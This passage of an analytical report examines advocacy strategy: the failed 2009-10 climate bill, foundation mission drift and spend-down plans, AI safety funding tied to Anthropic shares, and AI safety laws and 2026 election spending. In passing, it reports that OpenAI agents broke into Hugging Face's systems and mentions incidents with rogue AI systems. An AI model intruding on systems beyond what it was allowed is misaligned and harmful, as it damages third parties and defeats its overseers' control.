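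The market did not last. Congress had not given the EPA power to tighten the cap in response to new evidence about fine particles. The agency tried to do so by regulation in 2005, but in 2008 a federal appeals court rejected the new rule because it did not make each state control the pollution it sent to its neighbours. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. Later rules restricted trading between states, and by 2012 a permit cost 56 cents.

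### The climate bill of 2009 and 2010

Krupp and other environmentalists tried to repeat the success of 1990 with carbon dioxide. In 2007 EDF and several other large environmental organizations formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership with the heads of major companies. They negotiated a plan for a cap on emissions across the whole economy and published it in January 2009, just before Barack Obama took office. The partnership knew that some Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against a cap, so it relied on its business members to win Republican votes.

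In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, no version came close to the 60 votes needed to advance, and Senate leaders stopped trying to pass one in July 2010.

Skocpol (2013), a Harvard political scientist, argues in *Naming the Problem* that the climate campaign failed because it relied on a deal among insiders and had too little organized public support. She thinks the reformers copied the acid rain campaign without noticing how far the Republican Party had moved since 1990. In the summer of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted members of Congress at public meetings. Climate campaigners had spent heavily on negotiations and national advertising, and had few local groups that could respond to the activists.

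Her main evidence is a comparison with Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010. Teles and Schmitt also drew this comparison. Health reformers bargained with industry too, but the coalition Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over about two years organizing unions and community groups across the country. In the last weeks, when the bill was in danger, these groups pressed hesitant Democrats to vote for it, even though it no longer contained the public insurance plan they had campaigned for.

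Both bills faced the same recession and the same president, so the comparison weakens two popular excuses for the climate bill's failure. It is less convincing about the Senate. Health reform passed there with votes from 58 Democrats, two independents and no Republicans. The climate bill could not pass that way because too many Democrats came from states that depended on coal or oil. More pressure from the left would have helped only if it had moved those senators or some Republicans.

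Eric Pooley of EDF replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the partnership was only one part of a plan that also included public campaigning. He thought the plan was sound but the campaigners carried it out badly. He also blamed the recession, Obama's decision to put health care first, and oil companies' spending. He argued that there had been no time to build a grassroots movement because the opportunity opened by the 2008 election would not last. He may be right, but he also concedes that there was no such movement when the Senate took up the bill.

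In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, the journalist David Roberts agreed with much of Skocpol's account. But he thought the cap-and-trade bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised the insiders' strategy. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that the Senate's rules were not simply bad luck, because in April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats had voted to rule out passing climate legislation with 51 votes. They did not want to face a decision that would divide their voters, and she thought only pressure from their states could change that.

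Polarization is the strongest rival explanation. In 1990, 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber voted for the clean air bill, while 4 percent of House Republicans voted for the climate bill in 2009. By then, conservatives were attacking a method that Republican administrations had championed, calling it "cap-and-tax". A carbon cap would also have raised energy prices for almost every household, whereas the acid rain programme regulated power plants and had little effect on electricity prices. The climate bill would have auctioned 15 percent of permits at first and more later, leaving fewer to give away in return for votes.

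Skocpol is probably right that a bargain with business could not have passed the Senate by then, but it is less certain that a broad movement could have got a bill through. The insiders of 1990 had not built a movement either, but they had a Republican president who had promised voters a cut in acid rain and a Congress where both parties were willing to vote for one.

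## Why do some foundations drift from their purpose, and does a closing date prevent it?

Foundations paid for much of the work in these histories, from Aaron Director's antitrust research to Project 88. Some kept to one purpose for decades, but others ended up funding things their founders' families disliked, a change known as mission drift. One remedy is a spend-down, in which a foundation gives away all its money and closes by a set date. A closing date seems mainly to make a foundation spend faster, while the choice of trustees does more to keep it to its purpose.

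### How the Ford Foundation changed

Foundations can drift even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Trustees eventually take over control of the money from the founder and then choose their own successors. The staff they hire from universities and charities bring their professions' views about which problems matter. If the charter is broad, trustees and staff can reinterpret it without breaking any rule. A foundation with a permanent endowment also keeps receiving investment income whatever it does, whereas a charity can lose its donors by disappointing them.

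Henry Ford and his son Edsel created the Ford Foundation in 1936, largely to keep the car company in the family after the federal government raised inheritance taxes. Its charter allowed almost any scientific, educational or charitable purpose. By the time both men had died, it was the richest foundation in the world and had no particular mission. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, asked a committee led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither to propose one. According to the Ford Foundation, the trustees unanimously accepted the committee's plan in 1949, which turned a local Detroit charity into an international organization working on poverty, peace, democracy and education.

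According to the Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of foundations, the Ford family gave up its majority on the Ford Foundation's board in the 1950s. In a 1973 interview, Henry Ford II called himself stupid for having "lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board". He had to fight for a grant to the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, because McGeorge Bundy, the former Kennedy adviser who ran the foundation, told him that hospitals were not part of its programme. Robert McNamara, by then a trustee, changed Bundy's mind, and the hospital got $100 million.

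Ford resigned on 11 December 1976, after 33 years as a trustee. In his letter, which Time quoted, he expressed pride in the foundation but also "frustration and sometimes plain irritation". He reminded his colleagues that the foundation's money came from competitive business, which he thought they did too little to support.

### The case for letting foundations change

Conservatives have used Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation as a warning to other donors. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, objects that a foundation cannot depart from intentions its founder never stated. Henry Ford II also appointed the Gaither committee and had a dominant part in choosing the foundation's senior officers. The Capital Research Center replies that Fleishman ignores the hospital dispute, but that dispute shows only that the family cared where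 the money went, not that the foundation broke an instruction. Fleishman is right about the charter, but the case still illustrates how a broad charter lets control pass to other people.

Ford's grants under its new mission also had large effects. The foundation helped launch RAND, supported the training of economists in Chile and Indonesia, and funded the first environmental law groups. It would have done little of this if it had been limited to Detroit or to promoting free enterprise, though people who dislike the results may think a narrower mission would have been better.

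A dead donor's wishes should arguably have limited weight for more general reasons too. Donors can't foresee which problems others will solve or which new ones will appear, and after death they can't change their minds, as most people do when circumstances change. The public also has a claim, because governments give up tax revenue when rich people endow foundations. But people may give less if they expect their successors to ignore their wishes, and trustees who override a founder are no more accountable to the public than the founder was. Trustees therefore have the strongest case for change when they adopt a new method for the founder's original aim, or replace an aim that has become pointless, and a weaker case when they simply prefer a different cause.

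Drift can also reverse. The Ford Foundation says it has invested nearly $380 million in Detroit and in institutions linked to the Ford family, and in 2019 it made Henry Ford III a trustee.

### Twenty-three years after John Olin

John M. Olin, who made his money in ammunition and chemicals, set up a foundation in 1953 and at first gave to ordinary causes such as Cornell, his old university. He was on Cornell's board when armed students occupied a building there in 1969. He decided to spend his fortune defending free enterprise and limited government.

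James Piereson, the foundation's executive director, described the plan in an article for the Philanthropy Roundtable. Olin told his trustees to give everything away during their working lives, which he expected to mean within about 25 years of his death. He followed the example of Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears and had argued that foundations should spend their money within a generation of the donor's death. Ford's resignation also convinced Olin that people who didn't share his principles would take over the foundation if it stayed open. The trustees were his business associates, mostly a generation younger, except for William Simon, a former Treasury secretary and outspoken defender of business, whom he made president in 1977.

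Olin died in 1982, and his foundation closed in 2005 after giving away about $370 million. National Review (2005) reports that the foundation devoted more of its resources to law and economics than to any other project. It funded programmes at leading law schools and helped to pay for Henry Manne's courses for judges. The Federalist Society received much less. Powerbase's *John M Olin Foundation*, a page on a campaigners' wiki, lists $4.79 million for the society between 1985 and 2005, less than a fifth of what Harvard received.

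Admirers of the Olin Foundation credit its closing date with much of its success. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* notes that the foundation spent $20 million a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, about three times what a permanent foundation of its size would have spent. Its assets fell from about $105 million in 1986 to $40 million in 1993, although its investments did very well. Olin's widow died that year, and the foundation received another $100 million from his estate. The trustees had known since 1982 that this money was coming, which must have made it easier to spend down the first bequest.

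The closing date explains the size of the grants better than it explains which grants the trustees chose. The trustees could not schedule the closure while Mrs. Olin was alive, and they first agreed on a period for it in December 1993. By then they had been supporting the Federalist Society and the main law-and-economics programmes for years. Olin's general instruction to spend within a generation may have encouraged them to be bold, but Simon and a board of Olin's friends would have encouraged that too.

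The schedule also made the foundation reluctant to start new programmes, which can take five or ten years to mature. Piereson worried about keeping good staff and the temptation to make "windfall" gifts just to get rid of the money. The foundation planned large final grants to carry its best grantees through the next three to five years. Stanford Law School, for instance, got $3 million, which brought its total to $8.2 million, according to the school's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*.

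Three years after the Olin Foundation closed, Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) described a movement that had lost its momentum and its funding. Robert Litan, then at the Kauffman Foundation, also blamed the movement's age, saying the subject had become narrow and highly mathematical. A permanent foundation could have kept funding the field, but the work it funded might have mattered less each year.

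### Volker, Bradley and Atlantic

The Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee is the most useful comparison with Olin, because it backed similar people but has no closing date. It became rich in 1985, when Rockwell International bought the Bradley brothers' company, and it hired Michael Joyce, who had been running Olin's foundation. Joyce funded many of the same think tanks and legal groups. More than sixty years after Harry Bradley's death, the foundation is still firmly conservative. It has kept its direction without a deadline, apparently by choosing staff and trustees who agreed with one another. One foundation isn't enough to show that this usually works, and Bradley has had large sums to spend for only about forty years.

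The Volker Fund shows that a foundation can go badly wrong even under a successor from the founder's family. William Volker, a Kansas City furnishings wholesaler, gave mainly to local charities. His nephew Harold Luhnow took over in the 1940s and turned the fund towards free-market ideas. It helped to pay for the first Mont Pèlerin meeting and for Hayek's post at the University of Chicago, so some of the most important early support for Hayek's movement came from a foundation that had drifted from its original purpose. In the early 1960s Luhnow, whom nobody had the power to stop, abruptly broke up the staff who had done this work and put money into a new centre. Its recruits included R. J. Rushdoony, a theologian who wanted society to follow biblical law, and David Hoggan, a historian who defended Nazi Germany's conduct before the war. The centre soon failed, and much of what remained of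 the fund eventually went to the Hoover Institution.

Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave his money away while he was alive, so he could still influence how it was spent. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, three years before he died. It gave more than $25 million to Health Care for America Now, the coalition that Skocpol credits with helping to save Obama's health reform. But Feeney came to dislike the foundation's turn towards political advocacy, and its president left in 2011 after a dispute over that change. The closing date and Feeney's involvement did not prevent a dispute over the foundation's purpose, but he was able to win it because he was still alive.

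In 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over two decades and close at the end of 2045. It had previously planned to continue for some years after his death.

### A billion dollars over ten years or forever

American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. Suppose a fund has $1 billion and earns 5 percent a year after inflation. If it pays out 5 percent at the end of each year, it can give $50 million forever. If it wants to spend everything in ten equal yearly grants, each grant can be

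$1 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) = $129.5 million.

Which plan is better depends on how long the money will be useful. The last two rows of the table assume a fixed chance each year that the opportunity ends for good, after which grants achieve nothing.

| | Spend over 10 years | Pay 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grants each year | $129.5 million | $50 million |
| Grants in the first 10 years | $1.295 billion | $500 million |
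| Left after 10 years | $0 | $1 billion |
| Expected useful grants, 1% yearly chance of the opportunity ending | $1.23 billion | $4.95 billion |
| Expected useful grants, 10% yearly chance | $0.76 billion | $0.45 billion |

The two plans are equal when the yearly chance is about 4.8 percent. The calculation treats every dollar spent before the end as equally useful. This favours the fast plan, because a foundation that more than doubles its grants will usually have to fund some weaker projects. The calculation also leaves out work that builds on itself. An early grant that trains people who train others could be worth far more than the same grant ten years later.

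### AI safety funders in a hurry

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have not announced a closing date, but they intend to give away nearly everything and promise in *Our Story* to continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that they are approaching a "spend-down rate". That describes how fast they are giving, and the end could still be far away if their wealth keeps growing. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50 percent in two years.

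Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The main reason for the increase is that many experts now expect AI to transform the world within a few years. An even chance that the decisive period will end within five years works out to about 13 percent a year, well above the break-even point in the example.

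Coefficient Giving also expects much more money from other donors soon. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so a grant now can prepare them to use that money well. EA Funds gave a similar reason for starting a fund that will make fast, early grants. But *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), which explains why Coefficient Giving is speeding up its giving in general, warns that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. If it doesn't, groups that have doubled their staff will have to shrink again.

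People who can judge grants are also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that the money would otherwise usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving has responded by cutting steps from its approval process, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed is defensible if time is short, but it again raises Piereson's worry about gifts made mainly to get money spent.

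Expecting rapid AI progress is therefore a strong reason to spend early, but it adds little to the case for a closing date as a guard against drift. Drift like the Ford Foundation's took decades, and the largest AI safety donors are alive and closely involved.

### Safety money in Anthropic shares

Much of the expected money is in shares of Anthropic, the frontier AI company that went public on 19 November 2026, and none of it has a deadline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund without announcing when it would distribute them. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company will match them, but many of these shares are likely to pass through donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal shares, but the pledges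 are not legally binding. Only part of this money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The share price already matters more than any grantmaker's plan. It fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day of trading to $87.64 at the close two trading days later, cutting the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $8 billion. That loss is roughly eight times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

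A donor who holds these shares also loses money if governments or public pressure slow Anthropic down, as some safety groups want. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that this weakens the groups' independence even if nobody gives an order. Organizations whose work fits Anthropic's plans will raise money easily, while those that want the company to stop will not, and over time the first kind will make up most of the field. Outside evaluators are a particular concern. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, depends on Coefficient Giving. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces further ties of money and staff between evaluators, AI companies and effective altruist donors. These ties are a conflict of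 interest, but neither writer shows that it changed an evaluator's findings.

Moskovitz is a counterexample among the donors. He invested early in Anthropic, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. On the day the shares began trading, he told the *New York Times* in a statement that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing" (reproduced in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). But a billionaire has less to lose by annoying the company than a research group that needs its next grant.

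Several years before it closed, the Olin Foundation moved all its money into bonds so that a fall in the stock market could not stop it from paying its promised grants. Anthropic's donors could do something similar by selling their shares, which would also end their financial stake in the company's growth. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to hold some of theirs until that November. But selling would not make the Public Benefit Fund independent, because Anthropic owns it.

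## Which channels has AI safety used so far, and what have they achieved?

AI safety's clearest policy achievements are laws in California and New York that require the companies training the most capable AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators, advocacy groups and experts negotiated both laws with little public pressure, and mass politics became important only in 2026. The movement has also changed how these companies behave, though mostly through promises they can withdraw.

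### Ideas and insiders at the AI companies

Arguments about catastrophic risk reached the founders of AI companies years before they reached governments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves if its goals differed from theirs. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book that August, and in 2015 he and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI, which promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Some of its researchers left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

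Governments began to pay attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met all three that month. The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took place a few weeks before Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm from AI.

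The ideas spread, but it is much less clear that they made AI safer. Fear of dangerous AI was one reason the founders built AI themselves, and their companies now race one another. Safety researchers also helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which later made ChatGPT a success. Other companies would surely have built such systems anyway, but perhaps several years later.

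The ideas had a clearer effect once someone turned them into a procedure. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, helped develop a scheme in which a company states in advance which abilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In May 2024, sixteen companies made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. No law required any of this, so the best explanation is that outside experts and the companies' own safety staff persuaded them, though the companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

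Insiders had less success when they tried to remove a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that three years later, after employees objected, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to a campaign group that opposed AI regulation. Employees who are hard to replace seem to have more power over these companies than board members do, and they don't always use it to promote safety.

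### Fellows, RAND and government institutes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs the movement's best-known talent network in Washington. It pays fellows who know about AI or biosecurity to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy supplied much of its early funding. By October 2023, according to Politico, Horizon's current and former fellows were working in three federal departments and for committees in both houses of Congress.

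That is evidence of access, but not of influence. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, and a fellow who drafts a memo for a senator leaves no public trace. Most fellows are also early in their careers. The Federalist Society's first student members took more than twenty years to reach the Supreme Court.

RAND's work on AI offers better evidence. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House. In 2023, RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI and biosecurity. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

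President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the threshold survived in California's bills and New York's act. Historians of lobbying look for documentary evidence such as a reused number, but this reuse does not show that RAND invented the threshold, or that the White House would have set no threshold without RAND's involvement. Officials who already wanted the rule may simply have asked RAND for help.

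Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and several companies agreed to let them test models. In 2025 the American institute found two security holes in an OpenAI agent, and the company fixed them within one business day. Neither institute can itself block a release. Both survived a change of government, but the new governments removed "safety" from their names and told them to focus more on national security.

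### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a youth group called Encode Justice and an economic policy group. California dropped most of the bill's stricter provisions before passing a law that the governor would sign.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
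|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
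| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Ideas and advocacy groups got SB 1047 through the legislature, where both houses passed it by wide margins in August 2024. Polls found that most Californians liked the bill, but few were following it closely enough to punish a legislator who voted no. Anthropic's lobbying led to some of the late changes. After the company objected, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

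Opponents of the bill also had institutions and well-placed people on their side, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, leading technology investors, former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and so would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings. This was a serious argument, but it also suited a governor whose state depends on taxes from technology companies, and the bill's supporters had no comparable leverage over him.

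Newsom then asked three experts to lead a working group: Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders test the models. Opponents of SB 1047 found the report hard to dismiss because Li had also opposed the bill.

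The dates suggest that the report influenced Wiener's new bill, SB 53. The bill protected whistleblowers when he introduced it in January 2025, but he added the disclosure rules only in July, after the report came out. Newsom's office said the law followed the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. He may have created the group mainly to gain time, but its advice gave him a bill he could accept without reversing himself.

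SB 53 was also easier to accept because the largest companies already published safety frameworks. The law made METR's voluntary scheme mandatory, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. This looks like a real achievement for the movement's institutions, though a modest one, because a company can satisfy much of the law by continuing to do what it had promised.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic assembly member with a degree in computer science, co-wrote it. The original version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to weaken it and bring it closer to California's law. Large developers must still report safety incidents and publish information about their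 safeguards (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The bill came about because of advocates, but most of the cuts were probably due to industry's access to the governor. California's law also gave Hochul a template that the companies could accept.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

People who worry about catastrophic risk run Anthropic, so its decisions are a good test of what insiders can achieve. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research to make AI more capable.

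The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of Anthropic's delay. One reason is surely that competitors keep working during the delay, as do Anthropic's own researchers on smaller experiments. The estimate is modeled and covers only the effect of the delay itself. The benefit could be much larger if other companies copied Anthropic, or if better security prevented someone from stealing the AI model.

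No law required the delay, so it is hard to explain without considering who ran the company. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and may have wanted to reassure customers and regulators, but postponing its main product is an expensive way to do that. Insiders can apparently slow down a company they control, but this has very little effect on when anyone builds dangerous AI.

### The 2026 midterms

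In 2026 both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on congressional elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wanted light rules and a federal law that would override stricter state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, jointly gave the same amount. Its main opponent, Public First, supported candidates of both parties who favoured stronger safeguards. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

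AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), with $44.4 million supporting regulation and $27.9 million supporting the industry. The industry figure is probably too low, since Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million for Leading the Future in mid-October, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* put the group's spending at $37.3 million by late November. Using the November figure raises the total to almost $82 million and lowers the pro-regulation share from 61 to 54 percent. Supporters of regulation spent more on either count, though these counts predate the post-election reports that committees had to file by 3 December.

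Anthropic's $40 million does not belong in these totals. The company gave it in two equal parts to Public First Action, the nonprofit parent of the Public First network, for education and policy work. Anthropic (2026) says that the group can't use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that this surprised many people, who had expected the first $20 million to pay for campaign ads. Anthropic employees did pay for campaigning, and Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei and almost $2.2 million from five colleagues.

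The restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for education and other donors' money for elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) appeared before Anthropic's second gift, so about three-quarters of that sum came from other donors.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Despite the greater spending on his behalf, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

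The November results closely followed party lines. The table shows the outcomes Gage reports. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats and counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted only once, although two groups opposed him.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Backed by Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Opposed by Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together | 1 lost | 9 lost |

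Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Wiener, whom Public First backed, won in San Francisco, where a Democrat would have won in any year. Party alone was enough to guess the results for eleven of the other twelve candidates in the first two rows. The exception was Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. Some of the money could hardly have affected the November results because the groups spent it in primaries, as *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) points out for Ricketts and others.

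The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is more informative than the nine Republican defeats, since the wave can't have hurt him. But he is only one candidate, and a better test would compare the swing in races the groups entered with the swing in similar races they ignored. Even this comparison could mislead if the groups picked candidates who were already gaining.

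It is also unclear how many people based their vote on AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll is consistent with his view, because voters can call several issues major factors.

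Many of the groups' ads were not about AI, so a victory won with such ads is poor evidence of support for any AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The spending may have affected politicians more than voters. When Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, legislators had reason to fear that supporting regulation would end their careers. Its defeats and the arrival of a comparably funded rival have made that threat much weaker. Wiener will also bring his experience with two state bills to Congress, but none of this has yet led to a federal law.

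### Effective altruism as a target

The movement's success in placing people drew criticism. In 2023, Politico presented Horizon as a way for Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, to influence policy by paying congressional staff. Critics added that he had a stake in Anthropic and that licensing rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals. Some researchers also complained that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. The movement's reputation had already been damaged by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors.

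Horizon replied that funders had no say in where its fellows worked, and that fellows answered to the offices that chose them. Scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s, and technology companies spend far more on lobbying. These are good answers to the charge that donors gave orders, but they do not address how fellows are selected. A programme that chooses people who already share its outlook does not need to instruct them, as the Federalist Society's history suggests.

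Anthropic's role makes the charge of self-interest harder to answer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's donations and those of its opponents as parts of one industry's attempt to buy influence, worth over $180 million. Anthropic replies that it wants governments to be able to check its safety claims, fine it and block dangerous models. Such rules would bind Anthropic too, but a rich company can afford them more easily than a small one. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

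In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Effective altruism is an easy target because about 70 percent of its members lean left and most are young, white and male. President Trump also rejected the idea of an international AI slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just raised.

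The attacks do not seem to have made people less worried about AI. A Politico poll cited by Forlini found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The administration soon adopted a policy that AI safety groups had long wanted, so officials could apparently accept the idea while condemning the people who had promoted it. Hashim and Irwin report that in October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force asked Michael to set up ways of reporting AI incidents.

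### Did events do the persuading?

AI progress and incidents may have moved opinion more than any organization did. When ChatGPT appeared, Bostrom's book had been out for eight years, yet no major government had an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced one each within a year. Hashim and Irwin make a similar argument about the midterms. They list Leading the Future's mistakes but blame its troubles mainly on the year's incidents with rogue AI systems and on voters who wanted regulation.

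Much of the public reaction also had little to do with AI safety groups. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis which found that voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. People who oppose a data centre often worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over harm to children, using an approach borrowed from a case against Meta.

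Events therefore explain the timing of political action better than organizations do, but they explain the content of the laws much less well. A chatbot harming a teenager is not a reason to set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations or to demand a published plan for catastrophic risks. Without AI safety groups, California might well have passed an AI law in 2025, but it would probably have been about children, jobs or fake videos.

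The incidents also depend partly on the movement, because someone has to look for dangerous abilities and make them public. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and explained why. A company with fewer safety researchers might have noticed the danger later or kept quiet about it, and legislators would then have had one less reason to act.

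## Which lessons carry over to AI safety, and where do the comparisons fail?

Most of the movements in these histories had decades to work, but people who expect extremely capable AI by 2030 do not. The methods the movements used in the last few years before a policy changed, such as drafting a proposal and finding the right official to give it to, carry over to AI safety fairly well. Slower methods, such as training students who might hold office twenty years later, carry over only if extremely capable AI takes longer to arrive.

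### How long earlier movements waited

The table shows the number of years from a movement's founding, or from the first proposal of its main idea, to its first major policy result. The last column adds that number to 2027.

| | Start | First major result | Years | Same wait from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market economists in Britain | Mont Pelerin Society, 1947 | Thatcher's election, 1979 | 32 | 2059 |
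| Chicago economists in Chile | University agreement, 1956 | Shock programme, 1975 | 19 | 2046 |
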